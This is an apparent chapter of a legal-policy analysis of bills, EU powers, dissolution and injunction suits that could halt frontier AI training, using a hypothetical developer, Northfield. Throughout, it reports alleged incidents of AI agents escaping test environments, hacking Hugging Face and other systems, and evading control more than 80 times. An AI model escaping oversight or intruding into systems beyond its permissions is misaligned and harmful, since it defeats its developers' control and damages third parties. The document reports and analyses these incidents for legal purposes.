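In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would create something close to a licence. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not deploy its model and would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

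But the bill sets no pass mark. The department would give the company a report on the risks it found, and a model with terrible results could still go on sale if its developer had cooperated. The bill also defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the company, so Northfield could keep using N5 internally and finish training N6. Licensing comes up only in a plan that the department would have to send Congress within 360 days, which must recommend "licensing requirements" among other measures. The department would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, and the bill lists nationalisation as one.

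The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. A year later, its sponsors were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (15 September 2026). Senate leaders were negotiating a different measure. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a proposal to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable precautions. Negotiators were also discussing a power to block unsafe models, which companies could challenge in federal court, and a bar on states enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

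The Sanders bill goes much further. Its House version applies to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. That is a tenth of the Hawley-Blumenthal threshold and ten times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. The pause would stop training and new releases, and would also bar anyone from modifying or fine-tuning a covered model. Northfield could keep selling N4 but, unless the ban has an exception for repairs, could not retrain it to fix a safety flaw.

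Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the new Department of Artificial Intelligence, which would license companies after the pause, could also order a dangerous system modified, disconnected from the internet or disabled. The prison terms would apply to certain decision-makers, and to individuals outside the companies, who violated the law recklessly, meaning they consciously disregarded a substantial risk. Other people could be banned from the industry for ten years.

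The permanent ban may reach further than its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, intend. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A hostile regulator could argue that models already on sale meet that test, despite Casar's assurance about ChatGPT. Both versions of the bill are in committee. In March, Sanders also introduced a less direct bill (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards. It would not affect N6, which is training in a data centre that already exists.

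Two more proposals appeared in early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the commerce secretary block a release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates SAFE above its rivals because it would also let officials limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Those provisions could slow N6, which a licence for release alone would not. Most of them would take effect only 18 months after the draft became law, although the secretary would have emergency power to halt a model almost at once.

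Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would license the company itself, drawing on the supervision of national banks. Any AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter, and to approve it again every ten years. Executives would certify the company's safety every quarter under penalty of perjury. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that the proposal is still a framework, not a bill, and does not define "AI company". The proposal would also make each renewal a political vote, whereas a nuclear operator applies to a specialist agency that must give reasons for its decisions.

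The November elections improved the prospects of all these proposals, but none is likely to become law soon. From January the Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump has suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI, so any licensing law would need many Republican votes or a change of mind from him. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts a difficult fight.

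### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act does not require a licence for general-purpose models. A developer that uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but need not wait for an answer. The Act presumes that a model trained with that much computation poses a "systemic risk". Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce Article 93, which lets it require a developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as stopping further supply, and recall as taking the system out of use among those who already have it.

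A company that ignores what Article 93 calls a "request" can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Based on Anthropic's annualised revenue in June, 3 per cent would be about $1.4 billion. The Commission can test the model before making a request, and it can accept binding promises from the company instead of imposing a measure. The company can sue in the EU's courts. Before ordering mitigation, the Commission must have found "serious and substantiated concern" in an evaluation. A withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate" under the article, though judges would probably expect strong evidence for such a drastic measure.

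A recall would apply only in the EU. Northfield would lose its European customers for N4 but could still sell the model in America and train N6 there.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers the intrusion into Hugging Face, which began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and on a plain reading that puts an agent's escape from a test outside the Act. But Article 55 obliges developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its use, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines apply that duty from the start of the main training run. The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act's definition of that phrase is written for planned trials, so an escape probably would not count.

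No EU court has settled the question. The wider reading fits the purpose of Article 55, since the risks of developing a model arise mostly before its release. But it helps less with Article 93, because the Commission cannot withdraw a model that was never on the market. If N5 escaped from a test, the Commission's best opportunity to act would come when Northfield tried to sell it in Europe. Officials could then treat the escape as evidence of systemic risk.

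### Asking a court to dissolve the company

An American state can ask a court to dissolve a corporation it has chartered. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations with headquarters in San Francisco. Section 284 of Delaware's corporation law lets the state's attorney general ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of corporate powers. Judges have treated this as a remedy for serious and persistent abuse, such as running a company to commit fraud. Lawfully building a dangerous product does not obviously qualify, and a single accident almost certainly does not.

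California's statute covers companies that have "seriously offended" against the laws regulating corporations or have fraudulently abused their powers. If the company can fix the problem, the attorney general must give it 30 days' notice to do so before suing. The statute applies only to corporations formed in California, so the state cannot use it to dissolve OpenAI or Anthropic. The state could at most challenge their right to do business there.

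California has more influence over OpenAI through its power to supervise charitable assets. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it needed California and Delaware to accept a restructuring that turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The two states' attorneys general let it proceed on conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the nonprofit can stop a model's release even if the model meets the company's own criteria. OpenAI must also notify the states of significant changes in its governance.

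These conditions are easier for the attorneys general to use than dissolution. If OpenAI overruled the safety committee, either state could ask a judge to enforce the agreement without having to prove that the whole enterprise was an abuse. The agreement gives the states less power over training, however, because the committee's express power of refusal concerns release. Anthropic did not begin as a charity and has made no comparable agreement.

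If Delaware nevertheless won a judgment against Northfield, the court could appoint a receiver to wind up the business, pay the creditors and distribute what remained to the shareholders. A receiver's ordinary duty is to get a good price for the assets, including the model weights. Other companies may also hold rights that survive the dissolution. Under terms announced with the restructuring, Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, so dissolving OpenAI would not by itself take the technology out of use. When the Allies broke up the chemical company IG Farben after the Second World War, its factories likewise passed to successor firms. The surrender requirement in the Sanders bill is meant to prevent this.

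### The National Rifle Association and Arthur Andersen

In August 2020, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association, the largest American gun-rights group, which had held a New York charter since 1871. She alleged that its leaders had diverted millions of dollars to themselves and their associates. Justice Joel Cohen dismissed the dissolution claims in March 2022. He thought the allegations of greed were grim, but the alleged victims were mainly the association and its members, and he did not find the kind of harm to the public that would justify a "corporate death penalty". He also worried about the free-speech rights of millions of members and pointed to narrower remedies.

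James won narrower remedies. In 2024 a jury found the association's former leader, Wayne LaPierre, liable for $5.4 million in misspending, and Cohen barred him from paid office there for ten years. An attorney general suing an AI company could allege much greater danger to the public than James did, which would answer Cohen's main objection. The company would still reply that an injunction against N6, or the removal of its chief executive, could address the danger without dissolving the company. Cohen's ruling does not bind a Delaware judge, but any court would take that argument seriously.

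Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, collapsed although no court ordered its dissolution. Its staff had shredded documents about the energy company Enron as regulators began investigating. Federal prosecutors indicted the firm in March 2002, clients began to leave, and a jury convicted it of obstruction in June. Federal rules bar a convicted felon from auditing public companies, so Andersen stopped auditing them at the end of August. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction, because the judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding that anyone at the firm knew they were doing wrong. By then the firm had only a few hundred employees left, of the roughly 28,000 it had once employed in the United States.

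The conviction destroyed Andersen because the firm could no longer hold a permission it needed, and because its clients were paying for its good name. Northfield depends less on permission and reputation. After a felony conviction, it might lose government contracts and frighten its lenders, but it could still legally train N6, and many subscribers would keep using N4 as long as it worked well. If Congress created a licence and barred convicted companies from holding one, a prosecutor could destroy Northfield by winning a conviction, as the Justice Department did with Andersen.

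Andersen's partners and staff took their skills and clients to rival firms, and the Supreme Court's reversal came too late to bring them back. If the government had also destroyed Northfield's weights before the company won an appeal, Northfield would have to retrain its models. That is a reason to seal the weights under court control until the appeals are over.

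## Asking a court to stop AI development

A court can order a company to stop doing something without dissolving the company, and it can do so before a trial. A lawsuit can last for years, and Northfield would finish N6 long before a verdict. A claimant can therefore ask for a preliminary injunction (called a temporary injunction in Florida), which restrains the defendant until the judge decides the case.

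### What a claimant must show before trial

The plaintiff first needs standing to sue, which in federal court means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant causes and that a court order would probably remedy. State courts set their own standing rules. Public officials who sue to enforce a statute usually need no injury of their own.

The judge then estimates who will probably win and compares what each side would suffer in the meantime. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups tried to restrict the US Navy's sonar training because it could hurt whales. The Supreme Court ruled that irreparable harm must be likely, not just possible, to justify an injunction, and that the judge must also consider the public interest. California's courts use a sliding scale, so a claimant who faces very grave harm can get an injunction with a weaker case, as long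 as the claimant has some chance of winning at trial.

Judges want evidence that a harm is probable. They seldom multiply its probability by the number of lives at stake, because a claimant could then stop almost any activity by alleging a large enough disaster. By that calculation, even a one-in-a-thousand chance that N6 kills eight billion people amounts to an expected loss of eight million lives, which would seem to outweigh anything weighed against it.

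Northfield would suffer too, because it would pay for idle chips and rivals outside the court's reach might overtake it. A private claimant in California normally has to post a bond before a preliminary injunction takes effect, to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. Most nonprofits could not come close to affording a bond that covered even a few weeks of a frontier company's losses, but the state does not have to post one.

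### The nonprofits' case in San Francisco

The four nonprofits that sued on 12 November 2026 are Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. Their lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, is a former attorney general of New Jersey. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the break-in at Hugging Face, then lists other incidents from the autumn. AI agents allegedly tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts.

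California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems;
- developing superintelligence or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that at least matches humans at most mental tasks;
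- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

Only the first two would clearly stop N6. The other three concern deployment, and the companies could argue that a model escaping from a test is not a deployment.

A business practice is "unlawful" under this statute only if it breaks some other law. No California statute forbids developing superintelligence, so the nonprofits rely on public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public. California's definition covers anything that injures health or obstructs the free use of property. The nonprofits allege both and count computer systems as property, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They have the best evidence for the hacking claim because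 the intrusions have already happened, and computer intrusion can also break other laws. Their claim against superintelligence is much harder to prove because superintelligence does not yet exist. The statute helps a little by letting a court stop a company that only "proposes to engage" in an unlawful practice.

In California, a private party can sue directly over a public nuisance only if it has suffered a special injury, different from everyone else's. The Unfair Competition Law offers a way around this rule, but since 2004 it has required private claimants to have lost money or property. To meet this requirement, the nonprofits rely on the resources they diverted from other work. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court accepted this kind of injury from a doctors' group whose staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy, though time spent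 preparing the lawsuit did not count.

The four nonprofits will therefore need records of the projects they dropped. Heat Initiative may find this easiest, because its ordinary work is child safety. The Alliance for Secure AI will find it harder to identify work that AI diverted it from. All four would probably fail in federal court, because the US Supreme Court held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that a group cannot create standing by spending money to oppose what the defendant does.

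The plaintiffs want an order that would freeze each company at the level of its current best model and prohibit work on systems that improve themselves without human oversight, according to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*. A judge would have to decide what counts as more capable than the current best model. If Northfield retrained N6 to be better at chemistry and worse at coding than N4, the two sides could argue for months over whether it had broken the freeze.

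California judges sometimes decline cases that would require them to act as regulators. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeals court let a judge refuse to enforce nursing-hour rules at a chain of care homes because the state health department was better placed to enforce them. The nonprofits can reply that no state agency has the power to approve a training run, so the judge has nobody to defer to. The companies will say that the legislature intended this, because it regulated frontier developers in 2025 without forbidding them to train. That argument may persuade a cautious judge, but it is probably not a complete defence. California exempts conduct from nuisance claims only when a statute expressly authorises it, and the state's frontier AI law does not expressly authorise training.

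By 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no judge had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny. The complaint alone does not halt development, so to freeze development before trial the nonprofits have to file a separate motion supported by sworn evidence.

### Executives' warnings as evidence

Courts normally exclude out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they assert is true. An exception lets a claimant use a defendant's own statements against it, and the AI companies have made many that a claimant could use.

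Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs begin by quoting Altman, who said in 2015 that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and that "in the meantime" there would be "great companies created". On 25 February of that year he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". They attribute to Amodei the view, which Yahoo News reported on 18 September 2025, that AI's future has about a 25 per cent chance of going "really, really badly". They also quote Musk's 2014 remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon", and a 2025 Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

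A defence lawyer could answer most of this. Altman wrote his February post before OpenAI existed, and his line about great companies sounds like a joke. Amodei's estimate was about the future of AI as a whole, and presumably covers what other companies, governments and criminals might do with it. He gave no date and did not define "really, really badly", and he put the chance that things go well at three in four. He could also argue that the risk would be higher if Anthropic stopped and less careful companies carried on. A judge could not tell from any of these remarks how likely Anthropic's next model is to hurt anyone.

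On 10 November 2026, two days before the nonprofits sued, Anthropic told investors in its draft share prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. This statement is harder to dismiss than a casual remark, though lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus because a company can be sued for leaving out a serious one. The passage is good evidence of how large Anthropic thinks the harm could be, but much weaker evidence of how likely it is.

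Florida has collected more recent and more specific statements for its case. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* reports that the state quotes Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board. He wrote in September that he saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and that OpenAI was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. A judge needs this kind of evidence because it comes from inside the company and concerns the company's conduct in the near future. Also in September, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" unless it could make "an extremely strong case" that humans could keep them under control. A judge could hold OpenAI to that standard and ask to see its argument that humans can control its models.

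The warnings are stronger evidence that executives knew of a danger than that the danger exists. To prove the danger itself, the claimants will need expert witnesses, test results and the companies' incident records.

Using the warnings in this way also gives companies a reason to say nothing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said only that superintelligence raises "many important concerns", including keeping humanity in control of it, which is less useful to the nonprofits than Altman's warnings. If the nonprofits win because of what executives said in public, Northfield's lawyers will tell its staff to stop talking about risk.

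### Florida against OpenAI and Altman

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI entities and Altman on 1 June 2026 in rural Highlands County. He alleges that they marketed ChatGPT as safe while it helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and addicted children. OpenAI denies responsibility for the shooting that led to the state's criminal investigation. Uthmeier is suing under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and for negligence, defective design, failure to warn, misrepresentation and public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) argues that Altman is personally liable because he directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies and chose which features went into production.

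OpenAI moved the case to federal court, relying on the state's references to a federal children's online privacy law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida replied that it had cited that law but was not suing under it, and its complaint had expressly disclaimed any federal claim. Judge Cannon agreed with the state, as Dickerson reported on 14 September in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026). She wrote that the defendants had "clearly" failed to meet the requirements for federal jurisdiction.

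Two weeks later, on 28 September, Uthmeier filed a 39-page motion for a temporary injunction. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) sets out the six things he wants OpenAI barred from doing:

- developing any AI model without independent third-party guardrails and approval;
- offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida;
- collecting data from Florida children under 13 without first giving written notice;
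- misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy, or failing to warn about them;
- misrepresenting that ChatGPT has human attributes;
- letting ChatGPT prolong conversations to keep users engaged.

Five of the six requests concern the chatbot and how OpenAI sells it. The first would create something like a licence by court order, though no Florida statute sets a standard for the approver to apply. Uthmeier supports this request by citing OpenAI's own appeals for regulation. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," his office wrote, and in a video he invited Altman to join the request, according to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026).

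Florida argues that under the trade practices act it needs to show only a "clear legal right" to an injunction, by showing that it is likely to win at trial. If the judge agrees, the state may avoid the comparison of harms, but it would still have to connect the order to the wrong it alleges. If OpenAI deceived parents about ChatGPT, a judge can order it to stop deceiving them, but it is much less obvious why that would justify a ban on training the next model. The public-nuisance claim and the evidence of escaped agents are better grounds for the ban.

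Florida's two main arguments are also in tension. Uthmeier accuses OpenAI of hiding its product's dangers, but he also relies on years of public warnings by Altman, its chief executive. He can reconcile the two by pointing out that Altman warned the world about superintelligence while his company told parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers. OpenAI's lawyers will make the state explain this distinction, though a jury might well accept it.

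OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models. It had announced the pause on 25 September, three days before the motion, after an agent got out of a training environment and reached a public chatbot. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards in place", and that any policy should cover the whole industry, "not just one company". The pause makes an injunction look less urgent, but judges are wary of defendants who stop voluntarily and remain free to start again. If OpenAI means to get outside approval before resuming, an order would be only a small burden. Florida's motion was still pending on 12 November.

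Even if Uthmeier wins, he may not be able to stop training outside Florida. Tom's Hardware points out that the provision he relies on makes an injunction "effective throughout the state". The June complaint asked the court to stop the defendants' practices only "in the State of Florida", but the September request about new models has no such limit.

A court can sometimes order a defendant to act, or to stop acting, in another state. But OpenAI has its headquarters in California, and Florida bases its courts' power over the company on its business with Floridians. Training an unreleased model in a Texas data centre involves no Florida customers, though it could become connected to Florida if the model escaped and attacked a computer there.

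A Florida judge would have a stronger legal basis for barring OpenAI from offering Floridians a new model unless an independent body has approved its training. For each new model, OpenAI would then have to choose between seeking approval and giving up millions of users. The order would have much the same effect as a withdrawal from the EU market, and N6's training could continue. The San Francisco court has a clearer claim to control training, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California and their executives make the decisions there.

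### The other states' cases

The eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October have a similar problem connecting the alleged wrong to the remedy. Their allegations resemble Florida's. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the states say ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to improve it. The states want financial penalties as well as the bar on self-improving models that are not aligned with human values.

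Judges are supposed to fit an injunction to the harm the claimant has proved, and proof that a chatbot harmed a teenager does not show that self-improving AI is dangerous. They are also supposed to word the order clearly enough that the defendant knows what would put it in contempt, but there is no agreed test for whether a model is aligned with human values, and no agreed list of those values. If a court still made such alignment a condition of training self-improving AI, OpenAI could not train it without risking contempt, so the condition would amount to a ban.

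On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a narrower issue, how it tests models, alleging public nuisance and unfair competition. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company removed safeguards from experimental models, ran them in an environment it knew to be flawed and, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, missed signs that agents had already escaped. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that the company had publicly reported only 27 such incidents, and that losing control of an agent does not always mean it attacked anyone.

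One of Bonta's allegations is especially relevant to a halt. He alleges that when an agent escaped during a training run on 20 September, OpenAI's monitors detected it within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until a person intervened. OpenAI says Bonta is singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

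Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta is asking for secure test environments and better monitoring. Northfield could keep training N6 under such an order if it met those conditions. A judge can more easily check whether a test environment is connected to the internet than whether a model is aligned.

He also has a legal advantage over the nonprofits. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), when a public body sues under a law that provides for injunctions and shows that it will probably win, California courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. Bonta's case is therefore more likely than the nonprofits' to change how a frontier company works, though it asks for much less. He wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation, which would total only $400,000 if the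 court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations. The total would be far higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI allegedly misled, and Bonta also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged practices.

### A collider, a potato field and two nuisance cases

The companies' lawyers can cite *Sancho v. US Department of Energy*, in which the claimants also feared the end of the world. In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the US government from helping to complete the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The judge dismissed the case that September. She found that the US government had paid less than a tenth of the construction costs, and that this did not make the collider a federal project to which American environmental law applied.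 The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in August 2010 on the more basic grounds that a speculative fear of future harm was not an injury, and that an order against the US government would not have stopped a machine that a European organisation owned and ran.

The nonprofits are in a better position than the collider plaintiffs. They are suing the companies that own the models, in a state court with looser rules on standing, and some of the harm has already happened. The expert evidence also differs. Physicists who reviewed the collider found no danger, partly because higher-energy cosmic rays had been striking the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. Some of the warnings about AI come from the people building it. But the intrusions into computers do not prove that extinction is likely, so the companies can still call the nonprofits' fear of it speculative.

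State courts have occasionally shut down a dangerous activity before anyone was hurt. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a chemical-waste site and dig up the waste, although the operator had state permits. The villagers had expert evidence that the ground would sink into an old coal mine and release the chemicals. The nonprofits need equally strong testimony about how N6 would cause a disaster, and AI researchers disagree about this far more than engineers disagree about how ground sinks over mines.

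A campaigner once persuaded American judges to halt an experiment with a new technology. In 1983 the National Institutes of Health approved a plan by University of California scientists to spray potato plants with bacteria engineered to reduce frost damage. Jeremy Rifkin's Foundation on Economic Trends sued, and in 1984 a federal judge blocked the experiment and barred the agency from approving any other releases of engineered organisms. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit lifted the wider ban but upheld the block on the experiment because the agency had barely considered whether the bacteria might spread. Federal law required the agency to assess the experiment's environmental effects.

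Rifkin had to show only that a federal agency had skipped a step before giving permission, not that the bacteria were dangerous. No agency gives permission for N6, so opponents have no such decision to challenge. Under a licensing law, they could sue over every licence the regulator granted. Any delay might be temporary, though, as it was for the bacteria, which scientists sprayed in 1987 after further review.

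Florida, California and the nonprofits rely on public nuisance, which has a mixed record against manufacturers. In 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million for its part in the state's opioid epidemic. The state's supreme court reversed the judgment in November 2021, holding that nuisance law did not extend to making, marketing and selling a lawful product. It reasoned that selling a product seldom violates a right shared by the public, that a manufacturer loses control of its product after selling it, and that extending nuisance law this far might create endless liability.

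The argument about control is weaker against an AI company. Northfield runs N4 on its own servers and can change it or switch it off at any time, whereas Johnson & Johnson could not take back a pill that a patient had swallowed. And when a model escapes from a test, the company has not sold anything. Oklahoma's reasoning is therefore a bigger problem for the states' complaints about ChatGPT's advice to users than for Bonta's complaint about testing.

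California's courts have also been more willing to apply nuisance law to products. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), an appeals court held three companies liable because they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing that it poisoned children. They eventually settled for $305 million. Their knowledge was essential to the case, which is another reason the nonprofits quote so many executives. But the order in *ConAgra* required the companies to pay for cleaning up old paint and did not prevent a company from developing a new product.

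### The suit against slowing down

Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI arm also face an antitrust lawsuit from September 2026, which accuses them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. The allegation is unproven.

American antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and good intentions are a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that an association could not justify restraining competition by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. An agreement among frontier AI companies to train more slowly would face the same objection.

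The claimants still have to prove an agreement. Altman, Amodei and Musk have each publicly supported a slowdown, but companies may hold the same opinion, and even act alike, without conspiring. They may also jointly ask the government to regulate them, which antitrust law generally protects. Private messages that set a date or a limit on training would be much stronger evidence than essays and social media posts.

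A court order could give the companies some protection against antitrust claims, because a company that obeys an injunction it has fought has not made an agreement with its rivals. Altman could probably accept Florida's invitation without conspiring with anyone, since an order there would bind only OpenAI. A settlement would be riskier, because if all five defendants in San Francisco promised one another to freeze development, the antitrust claimants could present that promise as the agreement they have been alleging.

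## Constitutional objections to a halt in the United States

A president lacks the authority to stop all AI training, but Congress could supply it by statute. Congress may regulate business that crosses state lines, and Northfield is training N6 to sell it nationwide. If Congress did act, the companies would rely on the parts of the Constitution that limit its power. Most of these limits also bind the states, and several apply to injunctions as well as statutes, so the defendants in Florida and San Francisco can raise them too.

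### Whether a model is speech

The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". A halt could affect the code Northfield's engineers write, the training run, and the answers the finished model gives. The company has a different claim to protection for each.

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program that federal export rules classed as a munition. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held, two to one, that his source code was expression because programmers read it to exchange ideas, and that the government's licensing rules gave officials too much power to suppress it. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the opinion is not binding precedent.

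The Second Circuit, in New York, gave the government more room to regulate code in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley's hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The judges agreed that code is speech but upheld an injunction against posting the program, because the order targeted what the program did when run, not any idea it conveyed. That reasoning hurts Northfield, because a ban on training would let its engineers write and publish as much code as they liked and would only stop them from running it on a very large number of chips.

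In *AI + 1A* (2026), Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, makes the best case that the First Amendment protects training. Barthold argues that a company makes editorial choices when it selects training data, sets a model's objectives and designs its guardrails, much as a newspaper editor does. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court recognised a similar right for social media companies that select and arrange posts. But a ban on large training runs would apply whatever editorial choices a company made. The government would cite *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which the Court let New York use a nuisance law to close an adult bookshop, even though it sold protected books, because the state was acting against prostitution on the premises.

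Northfield could answer with *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). Minnesota taxed paper and ink but exempted the first $100,000 worth that a publisher used each year, so only a few large newspapers paid. The Supreme Court struck down the tax because a state that can single out a newspaper can threaten it, even by taxing ink rather than speech. Northfield would argue that it needs computing power as a newspaper needs ink, and that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations singles out a handful of companies just as Minnesota's exemption did. The argument is good enough that a careful judge would probably give a training ban some First Amendment review.

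The companies have a stronger claim for a model's output, though the only prominent ruling went partly against them. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that making it pay would violate its users' right "to engage in and receive protected speech", as quoted in Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. A University of Colorado law clinic, TLPC, replied in a brief that a model generates text by statistical methods, without human intent. Judge Anne Conway let the case go ahead. She was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", according to ABC News' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, but allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive it. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her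 reasoning.

The users' right to receive information may matter more than the company's right to speak. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. As Barthold points out, the decision protected the reader. A subscriber who lost N4 could make a similar claim without proving that a machine can speak. But most of the proposed halts would leave N4 on sale, and the right to receive what N6 might one day write is much weaker.

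OpenAI is defending its model's output in lawsuits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the attack, alleges that ChatGPT told the gunman how certain guns worked, when the student union was busy and what kinds of shooting attract attention. Brown (2026), in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, replies that this was neutral information and that people ask such questions for many harmless reasons. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that a chatbot is not liable for a criminal's use of facts and that ChatGPT is not a product, as Field (2026) reported in October. Joshi told the court that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Capriel 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield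 OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). She and other claimants have since amended their suits, and Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 25 November that OpenAI had asked the judge to dismiss the new versions.

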